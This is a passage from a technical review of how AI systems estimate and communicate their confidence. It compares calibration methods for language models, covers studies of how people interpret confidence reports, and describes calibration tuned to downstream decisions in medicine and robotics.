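| Deg | 0.782 | 0.135 | not tested |
| COTA | 0.698 | 0.283 | 0.502 |
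| Collab Calibration | 0.787 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 | not tested |
| SteerConf | **0.826** | 0.162 | 0.765 |

With the best prompt, a single statement of confidence ranked free-text answers slightly better than semantic entropy did with five samples. Averaging stated confidence over five samples improved the ranking further. The ECE figures for semantic entropy and Deg are less reliable because these methods don't produce probabilities, so Wang and Zhang had to convert the scores to probabilities using 50 examples.

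The benefit of sampling depended on how hard the questions were. On questions that combine facts, GPT-5-mini got about 62% right, and averaging its stated confidence over five samples cut its ECE from 0.118 to 0.029. On questions in a conversation, it got about 95% right and had an ECE of 0.010 without averaging. Averaging raised this to 0.108, probably because a few inconsistent samples lowered the confidence in many correct answers. SteerConf's ECE on the same task was even higher, at 0.440, which Wang and Zhang attribute to the prompt that asks for the most caution.

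The ranking changed on multiple-choice questions, which came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. T3 and UF, both designed for a known list of options, had the highest average AUROCs, at 0.858 and 0.856. SteerConf fell well behind, and COTA was no better than chance. Semantic entropy also did poorly, perhaps partly because a model can repeat a misconception consistently. But T3 can change a model's answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 got only 66% right with T3, compared with about 80% with most other methods.

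Ou and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Deg and EigV ranked first on average across seven measures and the four Qwen and Llama models, both when the models answered directly and when they reasoned before answering. The results for individual models vary much more than this ranking suggests. The table gives the AUROC for two models that answered directly.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: trivia | Qwen3-4B: programs | Llama-3.2-3B: trivia | Llama-3.2-3B: programs |
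|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.847 | 0.475 | 0.597 | 0.430 |
| P(True) | **0.858** | 0.636 | 0.487 | 0.530 |
| Stated confidence | 0.731 | **0.658** | 0.518 | 0.468 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.753 | 0.471 | 0.814 | 0.551 |
| Deg | 0.757 | 0.483 | **0.836** | **0.614** |

Deg was the best of these five methods for the Llama model on both tasks. For the Qwen model, P(True) and the answer's probability did much better than Deg on trivia, and the two methods that ask the model to judge itself did best on programs. The program results are uncertain by about 0.05 because the test has only 164 tasks. Agreement may also be harder to measure for programs, since very different code can do the same thing.

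Reasoning before answering made agreement far more useful in mathematics. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC of Deg rose from 0.457 to 0.884. Across all the models and methods that Ou and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, the ranking measures improved by 33% on mathematics and 4.5% on trivia, but fell by 2% on programming. Part of the gain in mathematics comes from better answers. Qwen3-1.7B solved fewer than one problem in ten without reasoning and about seven in ten with it, and two of the three ranking measures tend to rise with accuracy. The third, AUROC, does not, so better answers can't explain the improvement in Deg.

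When models reasoned first, the answer's overall probability fell ten places in the ranking of methods, while semantic entropy rose six. Long chains of reasoning contain many tokens that have little to do with whether the answer is right. Methods designed to use the reasoning ranked near the bottom. Wang and Zhang also found them weak, and suggest that COTA is too strict because two valid arguments can reach the same answer by different steps.

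Hobelsberger and colleagues found that models were badly overconfident when asked once to state their confidence. On school mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B stated an average confidence of 98.8% but got 65% right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.548. Using the probability of the whole answer instead gave an AUROC of 0.838. They judged CoCoA the most reliable method overall, but it needed ten extra samples per question and ranked answers only slightly better than answer probability on some tasks. Its AUROC was 0.014 higher on yes/no questions and 0.008 higher on reading comprehension, the same on trivia, and 0.052 lower on mathematics.

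This study conflicts with Ou and colleagues' results for the same size of Llama model on the same collection of trivia questions. In the earlier study, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.793 for agreement. In the later study, it had an AUROC of 0.597, compared with 0.836 for Deg. The studies used different prompts and agreement measures, and the difference is too large to come from chance alone. Details such as the prompt can reverse a ranking, so an engineer can't rely on a published one even if it covers her own model and task.

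The studies agree that stated confidence improves when the model answers several times, and that Deg did at least slightly better than semantic entropy in most of the comparisons where both 2026 studies tested them. Hybrid methods can do well, but one of them, BSDetector, ranked below Deg, EigV and the answer's probability when Ou and colleagues' models answered directly.

Most of the models in these tests are small, and all are weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Ou and colleagues found that larger models in the same family tended to have lower average uncertainty and higher accuracy. They take this as a sign of better calibration, but a more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated, and lower uncertainty can mean overconfidence.

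## Who uses the estimate, and in what form?

The comparisons of language-model methods measured how well each estimate matched or ranked the outcomes. To be useful, an estimate must also be in a form its user can read and act on. Users need different forms because they make different decisions.

| User | Typical decision | Useful form |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Which action has the lowest expected cost | All the probabilities, or a covariance matrix |
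| A person with one case | Whether to accept an answer or check it | One number, a short list or a phrase |
| A supervisor | Whether to delegate a task | A forecast for the whole task |
| A developer or evaluator | Whether a system is good enough to release | Estimates and outcomes from many cases |

Programs can use the most detailed estimates. Canal and colleagues give the example of a Kalman filter, which tracks a moving object by combining measurements from several sensors. It needs a covariance matrix for each measurement, which contains the variance of each coordinate and describes how errors in different coordinates vary together. To combine two independent measurements of a single coordinate, the filter averages them, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. Suppose two sensors place a car at 10 and 14 meters, with variances of 1 and 3. The weights are 1 and 1/3, so the combined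 estimate is 11 meters. If the second sensor wrongly reported a variance of 1/3, its weight would rise to 3 and the estimate would move to 13 meters. The filter could not use a 90% confidence that the object is a car in place of these variances.

A program that minimizes expected loss needs the probability of every outcome that affects the loss. Suppose a program books appointments for the patient whose scan gave retinopathy 0.60, macular degeneration 0.25, glaucoma 0.10 and healthy 0.05. An urgent appointment always has a loss of 1. A routine one has a loss of 10 if the patient has macular degeneration, because of the delay, and 0 otherwise. The routine appointment's expected loss is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the program should book the urgent one. If it received only "retinopathy, 0.60", the probability of macular degeneration could be anything from 0 to 0.40, and the program could not tell which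 appointment had the lower expected loss.

A developer needs many estimates to judge a system, and even their average may hide a problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Lowering every confidence score to correct the average would make the scores for the easiest tasks worse. Developers also decide how often a model should decline to answer. According to Yona and colleagues, most leading models rarely decline, so they answer more questions but make many errors.

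Canal and colleagues suggest that a readable distribution can be more useful to people than a calibrated one, and that prediction sets may be easier to understand because they either include or exclude each answer. User studies can test whether people understand a report as its designers intended.

### From the robot's estimate to the person's response

The robot's self-assessment is the first of four stages that Norton and colleagues describe. They divide the person's interpretation of the message into three levels: perceiving it, comprehending it, and using it to plan ahead (projection).

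Suppose the robot correctly estimates that it can't pick up a large screw, because the screw is too big for its gripper. The table shows how this estimate could still fail to help.

| Where it fails | What goes wrong | Metric that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | The robot has no way to indicate which screw it means | Communicability: how many kinds of information the robot can express |
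| Communication | The warning arrives after the person has started to rely on the robot | Delay between the assessment and the message |
| Perception | The person hears only "I am unlikely to succeed" | Accuracy when the person repeats the message |
| Comprehension | The person thinks the robot means a small screw | Number of questions about the meaning |
| Projection | The person sets the screw upright, which doesn't help | The person's predictions and changes to the environment |
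| Robot's perception | The person asks why, and the robot repeats its first message | Number of repeated questions and corrections |

The person can repeat the message back, as pilots and air traffic controllers do. This detects missing words, but someone can repeat a sentence perfectly and still misunderstand it. Other metrics are ambiguous. Frequent messages between person and robot may mean that they are coordinating well or that they are confused. Congruity, the agreement between the person's expectations and the robot's, can be high when both are wrong. Norton and colleagues also caution that researchers have not yet thoroughly tested some of the metrics.

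### A study of robot operators

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested whether a forecast made before a task helps an operator decide how much to delegate. They recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive, or abort the mission. Driving into a crater ended the mission in failure, and debris could send the robot off course when it drove itself.

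For each mission, the robot ran 100 simulations and calculated the FaMSeC score for expected outcome. Participants saw the score as one of five levels of confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, the computer chose the level at random instead. Everyone also completed missions without any report. Some participants had a robot that drove well, while others had one that made about half its moves at random.

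The payment scheme gave participants a reason to use the reports. They started each mission with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each manual move. If the only choices were to let the robot drive or to abort, aborting would lose fewer points on average when the chance of failure was above 60%.

Missions with calculated reports failed significantly less often than missions without reports (Cramér's V = 0.22, on a scale from 0, no association, to 1). The robot's driving ability had a stronger effect (V = 0.35). Participants also aborted more missions when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may have become aborted missions rather than successes.

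The reports did not significantly raise participants' stated trust, but they changed how participants behaved. Conlon and colleagues measured this with the control proportion:

(robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

If the robot makes 30 moves and the participant makes 10, the result is 0.5. Participants left more of the driving to the robot when its reported confidence was "good" or "very good" than when it was "bad" or "very bad". Conlon and colleagues conclude that the reports aligned operators' trust with the robot's ability.

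However, participants tended to follow the reports even when some were random. Reports can align trust with ability only if they are accurate, and an inaccurate one may lead an operator to rely on a robot that performs poorly. The main comparison of failures also left out the random reports, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from accurate information and how much from the extra caution that any warning might cause.

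### What people think confidence means

Before the robot study began, participants read a definition of each confidence level and took a short quiz. Chatbot users usually get no such training. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight people about designs that showed confidence scores such as 85%. Some took the score as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

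Only the first interpretation matches the definition of a calibrated confidence score. The last one is the most dangerous, because a person who thinks the system has already checked an answer has little reason to check it again.

Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most screenshots included a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or a combination of sources and confident or cautious wording. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Most of the interviewees had preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment labels produced slightly more trust, by 0.13 standard deviations.

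When participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while the answer's correctness had an effect of almost two standard deviations. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should express confidence conservatively, because people judge confident errors harshly.

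The experiment can't show whether a reliable indicator would help people detect errors, because high and low confidence appeared with both right and wrong answers. Participants also rated the answers without having to act on them. A chatbot that understated its confidence might lose less trust, but it would also make people check more correct answers.

Words are even harder to interpret consistently than numbers. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages read 80 answers with phrases that expressed different levels of confidence. For each answer, they gave the lowest and highest probability that the phrase suggested to them. The average range was 22 percentage points wide in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi. Terranova and colleagues therefore represent a phrase by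 a probability distribution instead of a single number.

Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to low-certainty phrases than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to high-certainty phrases. Some of this difference may come from the phrases themselves, because a language model wrote separate ones for each language. The study excluded six people who gave unexpectedly low probabilities to confident phrases or unexpectedly high ones to cautious phrases. They may have been careless, but if some of them understood the phrases differently, the study understates the disagreement.

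Despite this vagueness, words can give better confidence estimates than numbers. Terranova and colleagues found that when language models answered multiple-choice questions, probabilities derived from the models' hedging phrases were better calibrated than the percentages the models stated.

### Can people tell which answers are wrong?

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that calibration is often not enough to judge the risk of overreliance, and that researchers also need to study how people behave. One useful test compares how well a model recognizes its own errors with how well a reader does.

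In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The table shows the AUROC for the model's confidence and for the participants' estimates when the model wrote its explanations in its usual style.

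| Model | Questions | Model's confidence | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the participants. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them find errors. In a second set of experiments, participants averaged an AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

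Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, with cautious phrases for low confidence and firm ones for high confidence. They did this by keeping only the existing responses in which the wording happened to match, rather than running a new experiment. Both the calibration and the discrimination of the participants' estimates improved.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer, and better wording did not make their choices more accurate. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Few participants had expert knowledge of the subjects, so they had no good way to correct an error even if they suspected one. People who could consult an expert or search for the answer might benefit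 more from better wording.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people each answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model, which was right on four and wrong on four. Participants could also search the web. One group saw no uncertainty estimates. The other groups saw one estimate for the whole answer, one for each reasoning step, or colors that marked uncertain words.

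Marking uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. Estimates for the whole answer or for each step did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw estimates for each step also did fewer web searches and followed fewer links, so they seem to have used the estimates as a substitute for checking. None of the three forms reliably improved accuracy.

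The level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences. The word estimates came from token probabilities and the others from the model's stated confidence, and each group saw a different kind of display. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that real systems work this way, because each level of detail normally requires its own method. Their results are therefore more useful for comparing complete designs than for isolating the effect of detail.

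### When the person has information of her own

The participants in these studies mostly knew less than the model. But when a doctor knows something the model doesn't, even a calibrated score that she understands perfectly can mislead her, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

Suppose an eye-scan program sometimes mistakes dust on the lens for a sign of disease, but a doctor recognizes the dust. The table groups 200 patients by the program's confidence that they have the disease and by the doctor's confidence before she sees the program's.

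| Program's confidence | Doctor's confidence | Patients | Diseased | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Low | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 40% | High | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 60% | Low | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 60% | High | 60 | 54 | 90% |

The program is perfectly calibrated, because 40 of the 100 patients in its lower group have the disease and 60 of the 100 in its higher group do. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because 23% of the patients she has doubts about have the disease, compared with 72% of the others.

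If an unnecessary test does 1 unit of harm and a missed disease does 4, the doctor should test every patient whose chance of disease is above 20%, so the best policy is to test everyone except the third group. This leads to 66 unnecessary tests and 6 missed cases, for a total harm of 66 + (6 × 4) = 90.

But this policy requires the doctor to test a patient she doubts when the program's confidence is 40% but not when it is 60%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational decision-maker never becomes less willing to act when either their own confidence or the program's rises. Under that assumption, the doctor's best option is to test everyone, at a cost of 100. She could make an exception if she knew about the dust, but she would first have to discover that a higher score from the program is sometimes a reason not to test.

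Infinitely many such cases provably exist. The problem can occur even if the program reports the exact probability of disease given everything it can observe, because the doctor can observe things the program cannot.

The proposed solution is human alignment, which requires that the true rate of disease never falls when the program's confidence, the doctor's confidence or both rise. The maximum alignment error is the size of the largest violation, which in the example is the 15-percentage-point drop from 30% to 15%. Engineers can remove this error by calibrating the program separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, a form of multicalibration. The program would then report 30%, 50%, 15% and 90% for the four groups, and the doctor could test everyone above 20%. This requires giving the program the doctor's confidence before it reports its own, and having enough calibration data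 for each level.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the idea against existing data from 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and census records with advice from a program. Advice improved people's AUROC on all four tasks, but people with advice did better than the program alone only on the cities task, which had the best alignment. Results on the other tasks did not consistently follow alignment. People with advice almost matched the program on the census task, which had the worst alignment (79.9% against 80.0%), but fell further behind on the better-aligned art task (82.0% against 86.7%). The tasks also differed in many other ways, and the researchers asked for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

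*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a game with piles of 65 red and black cards. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the color of a card drawn at random and stated her confidence. She then saw a program's confidence that the card was red and could change her guess.

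Each confidence value came with two piles, one with more red cards than the value implied and one with fewer, so the program was calibrated on average. The researchers controlled alignment through the cards they showed. In the least aligned group, players tended to see too few red cards from the pile with more and too many from the pile with fewer. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in this group and 0.10 and 0.06 in two better-aligned groups.

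Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess more often in the better-aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points. But the groups had seen different selections of cards, so an engineer who can change only the program shouldn't expect a gain that large.

A fourth group, which provides a more realistic comparison, saw the same kind of misleading selections as the least aligned group, but the researchers had adjusted the program's confidence using data from 302 other players. The adjustment reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the share of best final guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong when players' first guess was already the best one and weak otherwise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit from finer adjustments or more calibration data.

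## How can an estimate be tuned to the decision it serves?

Calibrating a program separately for each level of a doctor's confidence fits the estimate to one kind of user. Canal and colleagues classify all self-assessment methods by whether they are fitted to a decision in this way. Engineers tune and judge **decision-agnostic** methods by general measures such as ECE, without considering how anyone will use the result. They tune **decision-aware** methods to the decision-maker's actions and costs.

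The same technique can be decision-agnostic or decision-aware, depending on how an engineer tunes it. Temperature scaling is decision-agnostic if she picks the temperature with the lowest negative log-likelihood, but decision-aware if she picks the one that leads to the lowest expected cost, as Canal and colleagues propose for a disaster-relief program.

Ignoring the decision has a practical advantage. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives the example of a company where one team makes forecasts and another uses them. If the forecasts are calibrated, the second team can treat them as probabilities without knowing how the first team made them. The company can also switch to a better forecasting model without changing its decision rules. But full calibration is hard to achieve when there are many possible labels.

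### Matching the predicted cost to the real one

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, require only that the loss a decision-maker calculates from the forecasts match the loss she actually incurs, which is a weaker condition than full calibration.

The appointment-booking program described earlier has a loss of 1 for any urgent appointment and 10 for a routine one given to a patient with macular degeneration. It books an urgent appointment whenever the forecast probability of that disease is above 10%. In this example, it handles 1,000 patients.

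| Patients | Forecast | True rate | Appointment | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5% | 12% | Routine | 400 | 960 |
| 200 | 25% | 40% | Urgent | 200 | 200 |

The hospital expects a total loss of 600 and incurs 1,160. The 15-point error in the second row does no harm here, but the 7-point error in the first row leads to the wrong appointments. If an engineer raises the first forecast to 12%, the program books urgent appointments for everyone, and both the predicted and the actual loss are 1,000.

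Zhao and colleagues call the forecasts decision calibrated if

E[*ℓ*(*ỹ*, *δ*(*p*))] = E[*ℓ*(*y*, *δ*(*p*))]

Here *p* is the forecast for an input, *δ* is a rule that turns the forecast into an action, *y* is the true label and *ỹ* is a label drawn at random from the forecast. The hospital can calculate the left side before it knows any outcomes. The right side is its actual average loss. The two sides must be equal for every pairing of a loss function from a chosen class with a rule that is optimal for some loss function in that class.

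One benefit is that the hospital knows its average loss in advance, which is useful because it may learn the true diagnoses late or never. The other is that it has no reason to distrust the forecasts:

1. The hospital's rule picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast, so no other rule has a lower predicted loss.
2. For every rule in the class, the predicted loss equals the actual loss.
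3. Therefore no other rule in the class has a lower actual loss.

How demanding decision calibration is depends on the class of decision-makers it must hold for. Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of a confidence score is the same as decision calibration for people who either accept the most probable label or say "I don't know". These people incur a loss of 1 for a wrong label and a smaller fixed loss for abstaining. So even a measure designed without a particular decision in mind suits some decisions better than others.

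At the other extreme, if the class contains every possible loss function, the whole output distribution must be right for each group of inputs with the same forecast. The amount of data needed to check this can grow exponentially with the number of labels. Zhao and colleagues therefore choose the class of all decisions with at most *K* actions. Their method corrects a trained model's forecasts as follows.

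1. It considers the ways in which cost-minimizing decision-makers could divide the forecasts among *K* actions, and looks for the division where forecasts and true labels differ most.
2. For each action, it calculates the average gap between the true labels and the forecasts.
3. It adds this gap to every forecast in the group, keeping the probabilities between 0 and 1.
4. It repeats the process until the largest discrepancy is below a tolerance *ε*.

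The number of rounds is at most proportional to *K*/*ε*², and with enough data the squared error of the forecasts does not rise noticeably.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, using a network that was about 90% accurate. Before the correction, a hospital using the forecasts to decide whether to treat each patient would generally have lost much more than predicted. After the correction, the actual loss almost matched the predicted loss. The researchers also generated 500 random loss functions with three actions each. About five rounds of correction reduced both the average and the worst gap between predicted and actual loss more than temperature scaling or the more flexible Dirichlet calibration did.

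The actual losses improved only slightly, however, so the main gain was more accurate estimates of those losses. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the method needed more rounds, overfitted more easily and helped less. The guarantee also holds only on average. It can reassure a hospital that treats many patients, but the hospital can't promise any one of them a low expected loss.

### Forecasts of quantities

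A similar problem arises when a model forecasts a quantity and the decision depends on a cut-off. For example, a hospital may schedule a new patient only if a current one is likely to leave within three days. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (2021), show that average calibration, the usual form, isn't enough here. It requires 10% of outcomes to fall below the forecasts' 10% points, 20% below their 20% points, and so on.

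Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of leaving within three days, and 80 leave. It gives each of another 100 patients a 30% chance, and 40 leave. Across both groups the errors cancel, since the model predicts 120 departures and 120 occur. But if the hospital schedules a new patient for each of the first group's beds after three days, it expects 10 beds to still be occupied and finds 20.

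Threshold calibration removes this kind of error by requiring average calibration separately on both sides of every possible cut-off:

P(*F*(*y*) ≤ *c*, given that *F*(*y*₀) ≤ *α*) = *c*

*F* is the forecast's cumulative distribution, so *F*(*y*₀) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *y*₀ (three days, for example). The condition must hold for every *y*₀ and for every *α* and *c* between 0 and 1. Sahoo and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a hospital to predict its average loss correctly for every decision of this kind, whatever loss each of the two possible errors causes. Their method finds the cut-off with the largest calibration error, splits the cases there, corrects each part with isotonic regression and repeats.

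On hospital-stay and protein data, this correction reduced the gap between predicted and actual loss more than any other tested. Average calibration did not reliably reduce the gap on the protein data. Calibrating the full distribution worked for simple forecasts, but with more flexible ones it could widen the gap and raise the actual loss, probably because few cases had similar forecasts to learn from.

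As with the skin lesions, accurate predictions of loss did not necessarily lead to better decisions. A model that gives every patient the same forecast, based on the overall distribution of stays, is threshold calibrated, but the hospital can't use it to predict which beds will be free. The method also covers only decisions with two actions, and it assumes that acting on a forecast doesn't change the outcome.

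Engineers can also include the decision in training. Marx, Zalouk and Ermon (2023), in *Calibration by Distribution Matching*, add a penalty to the training loss:

negative log-likelihood + *λ* × penalty

The penalty compares real outcomes with outcomes drawn from the forecasts. In the version for a known decision, it squares the difference between each action's predicted and actual expected loss and adds up the results. It can also sum over many users' loss functions, so a single penalty can cover, for example, clinics that use different cut-offs for the same blood test. Marx and colleagues add a second term that compares the forecasts themselves, to make the match hold for groups of similar forecasts and not just overall.

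Their main comparison used five datasets and measured the error in predicted decision loss. "Corrected" means that they recalibrated the forecasts after training.

| Data | Ordinary training | Ordinary, corrected | Penalty | Penalty, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.151 | 0.089 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| Medical spending | 0.476 | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.431 |
| Superconductors | 0.211 | 0.202 | 0.182 | 0.186 |
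| Blog posts | 4.087 | 4.090 | 4.051 | 4.067 |
| Facebook comments | 3.151 | 3.151 | 3.131 | 3.138 |

The penalty cut the error by 72% on the crime data, which had the fewest examples, but by less than 1% on the last two datasets. It also slightly improved the negative log-likelihood on all five, whereas correcting an ordinary model after training made it worse on four. Marx and colleagues still recommend a correction after training, because a penalty can't guarantee calibration on new data.

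### Adjusting confidence to a person's behavior

Decision calibration assumes that the decision-maker calculates each action's expected loss and chooses the action with the lowest. Canal and colleagues consider this unrealistic. People may ignore good advice or follow bad advice even when the confidence attached to it is accurate.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore predict how people will respond to advice and adjust the confidence it states accordingly. They first had 246 people in the United States identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a text or a person's income level from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their marker, which they did only about half the time.

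The researchers trained one small network to predict whether a person would change her response and another to predict by how much. They then looked for a way of displaying confidence that would lead to the best final responses according to these networks. The displayed value is

*g*(*A*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(*A*) × (*α*|*A*| + *β*)))

*A* is the logarithm of the odds of one of the two answers in the original advice. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the display shows the original probability. A larger *α* makes confidence rise faster, and *β* sets the minimum confidence shown. The recommended answer never changes. For example, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, an original confidence of 60% appears as 80%, 90% appears as 96%, and the displayed confidence is never below 73%.

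The fitted formula made the advice look more confident than it was. In a new experiment with 50 people per task, each person saw either the original or the adjusted confidence. The adjustment increased final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. With new participants in Britain, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The overall improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

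These conditions favored exaggeration. The advice was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, while people without advice had been right on only 64% to 73%, so persuading them to follow it more often would usually help. The gains were larger on the two tasks with the most accurate advice. An expert who knows more than the program might do worse with exaggerated confidence, and Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts. Their theory also allows for showing lower confidence to people who rely on a program too much. The "AI" advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, used as a stand-in for a model.

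The researchers acknowledge that the adjustment can mislead users and describe their methods as "not currently suitable for practical use". They wanted to show that engineers should consider the person and the program together.

### Choosing prediction sets for an expert

Another approach is to limit the answers the person can choose. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, give an expert a prediction set and require her to pick an answer from it. She doesn't have to judge when to trust the program, but she can't be right if the set leaves out the true answer.

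A small set makes the expert's choice easier but is more likely to leave out the correct answer. Conformal prediction controls this balance through the error rate, which engineers usually set to a round number such as 10%. Straitouri and colleagues instead choose the rate that makes the expert right most often. The table shows the trade-off with invented numbers.

| Error rate | Set contains the true diagnosis | Expert is right when it does | Expert is right overall |
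|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 85% | 81% |
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 20% | 80% | 99% | 79% |

To estimate the third column, the method uses the expert's confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each answer for each true label. Suppose that when a patient has retinopathy and every diagnosis is available, the expert says retinopathy 70% of the time, macular degeneration 20%, glaucoma 8% and healthy 2%. If the set contains only the first two, her estimated chance of being right is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20), or 78%. The method repeats this calculation over many labelled cases for every possible cut-off, which is feasible because there are only as many different cut-offs as calibration examples.

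In simulations with ten possible labels, an expert and a program that were each right 50% of the time were right 68% of the time when combined. Adding a weak program did little harm. An expert with 90% accuracy stayed at 90% when combined with a program that had only 30% accuracy. On CIFAR-10 photographs, people alone were about 95% accurate and one network was 93% accurate, while the estimated accuracy of the two combined was 99%.

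All of these tests used simulated experts, whose choices came from the same kind of formula that the researchers used to choose the error rate. The formula assumes that removing one option doesn't change a person's relative preference between the others, which often fails in real life. When Straitouri and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption, the simulated experts still benefited on CIFAR-10, largely because many sets contained only the correct label. But the restriction would frustrate the doctor who recognizes dust on the lens, because she could not choose a diagnosis that the program had wrongly excluded. The method also counts all errors equally, and the researchers leave other losses to future work.

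### Combining the person's answer with the program's

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, let a formula make the final prediction. The person gives a label *i* without any confidence, and the program gives a calibrated probability *m*_j for each label *j*. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(*j*, given both) = *φ*_ij × *m*_j / Σ_k *φ*_ik × *m*_k

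*φ*_ij is the probability that the person says *i* when the truth is *j*. Suppose a doctor calls 90% of healthy eyes healthy, but also 30% of diseased ones. She calls an eye healthy, and the program estimates an 80% chance of disease. The weight for disease is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the weight for a healthy eye is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the combined chance of disease is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. If the program had estimated 70%, the combined chance would have been 44%, and the final answer would have been healthy, as the doctor said.

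The program's calibration doesn't change its own answers, but it affects how often they override the person's. They do so too often when the program is overconfident and too rarely when it is underconfident. The table shows error rates on photographs from CIFAR-10 and on deliberately distorted photographs from ImageNet.

| Images | Person | Program | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
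| Distorted ImageNet | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

Kerrigan and colleagues needed as few as ten labelled images to fit the combination because they assumed from the start that people are usually right. The formula also assumes that, once the true label is known, the person's answer does not help predict the program's. This was roughly true in their data, but if a blurred scan misleads both the doctor and the program, the formula will treat their answers as independent even though the errors share a cause. The researchers tested only image classification, and they warn that people whose answers are fed into a formula may lose trust in the system and stop making an effort.

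Their method doesn't use the costs of errors, although Canal and colleagues list it as decision-aware. Since it outputs probabilities, a hospital can apply its own costs afterwards.

### Unknown costs and changing users

Tuning to a single decision works best if the consequences of each choice are known and stay the same. In hospitals, treatments and their consequences change, and a company that sells one model to many hospitals may not know the consequences at any of them. A model tuned to one cut-off may then be unreliable at another, as in the box game when the prize changes.

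Distorting a confidence score for one user can also cause errors when the score is used elsewhere. If a display raises 60% to 80% to persuade a hesitant doctor, a scheduling program that acts on scores above 70% will act on cases it should leave alone. Engineers could keep the original score for other uses, but the doctor may also adapt. Once she notices that only 60% of the "80%" answers are right, she may discount them, and the adjustment will no longer work as intended. Vodrahalli and colleagues assume that people's behavior stays fixed and leave such adaptation to future research.

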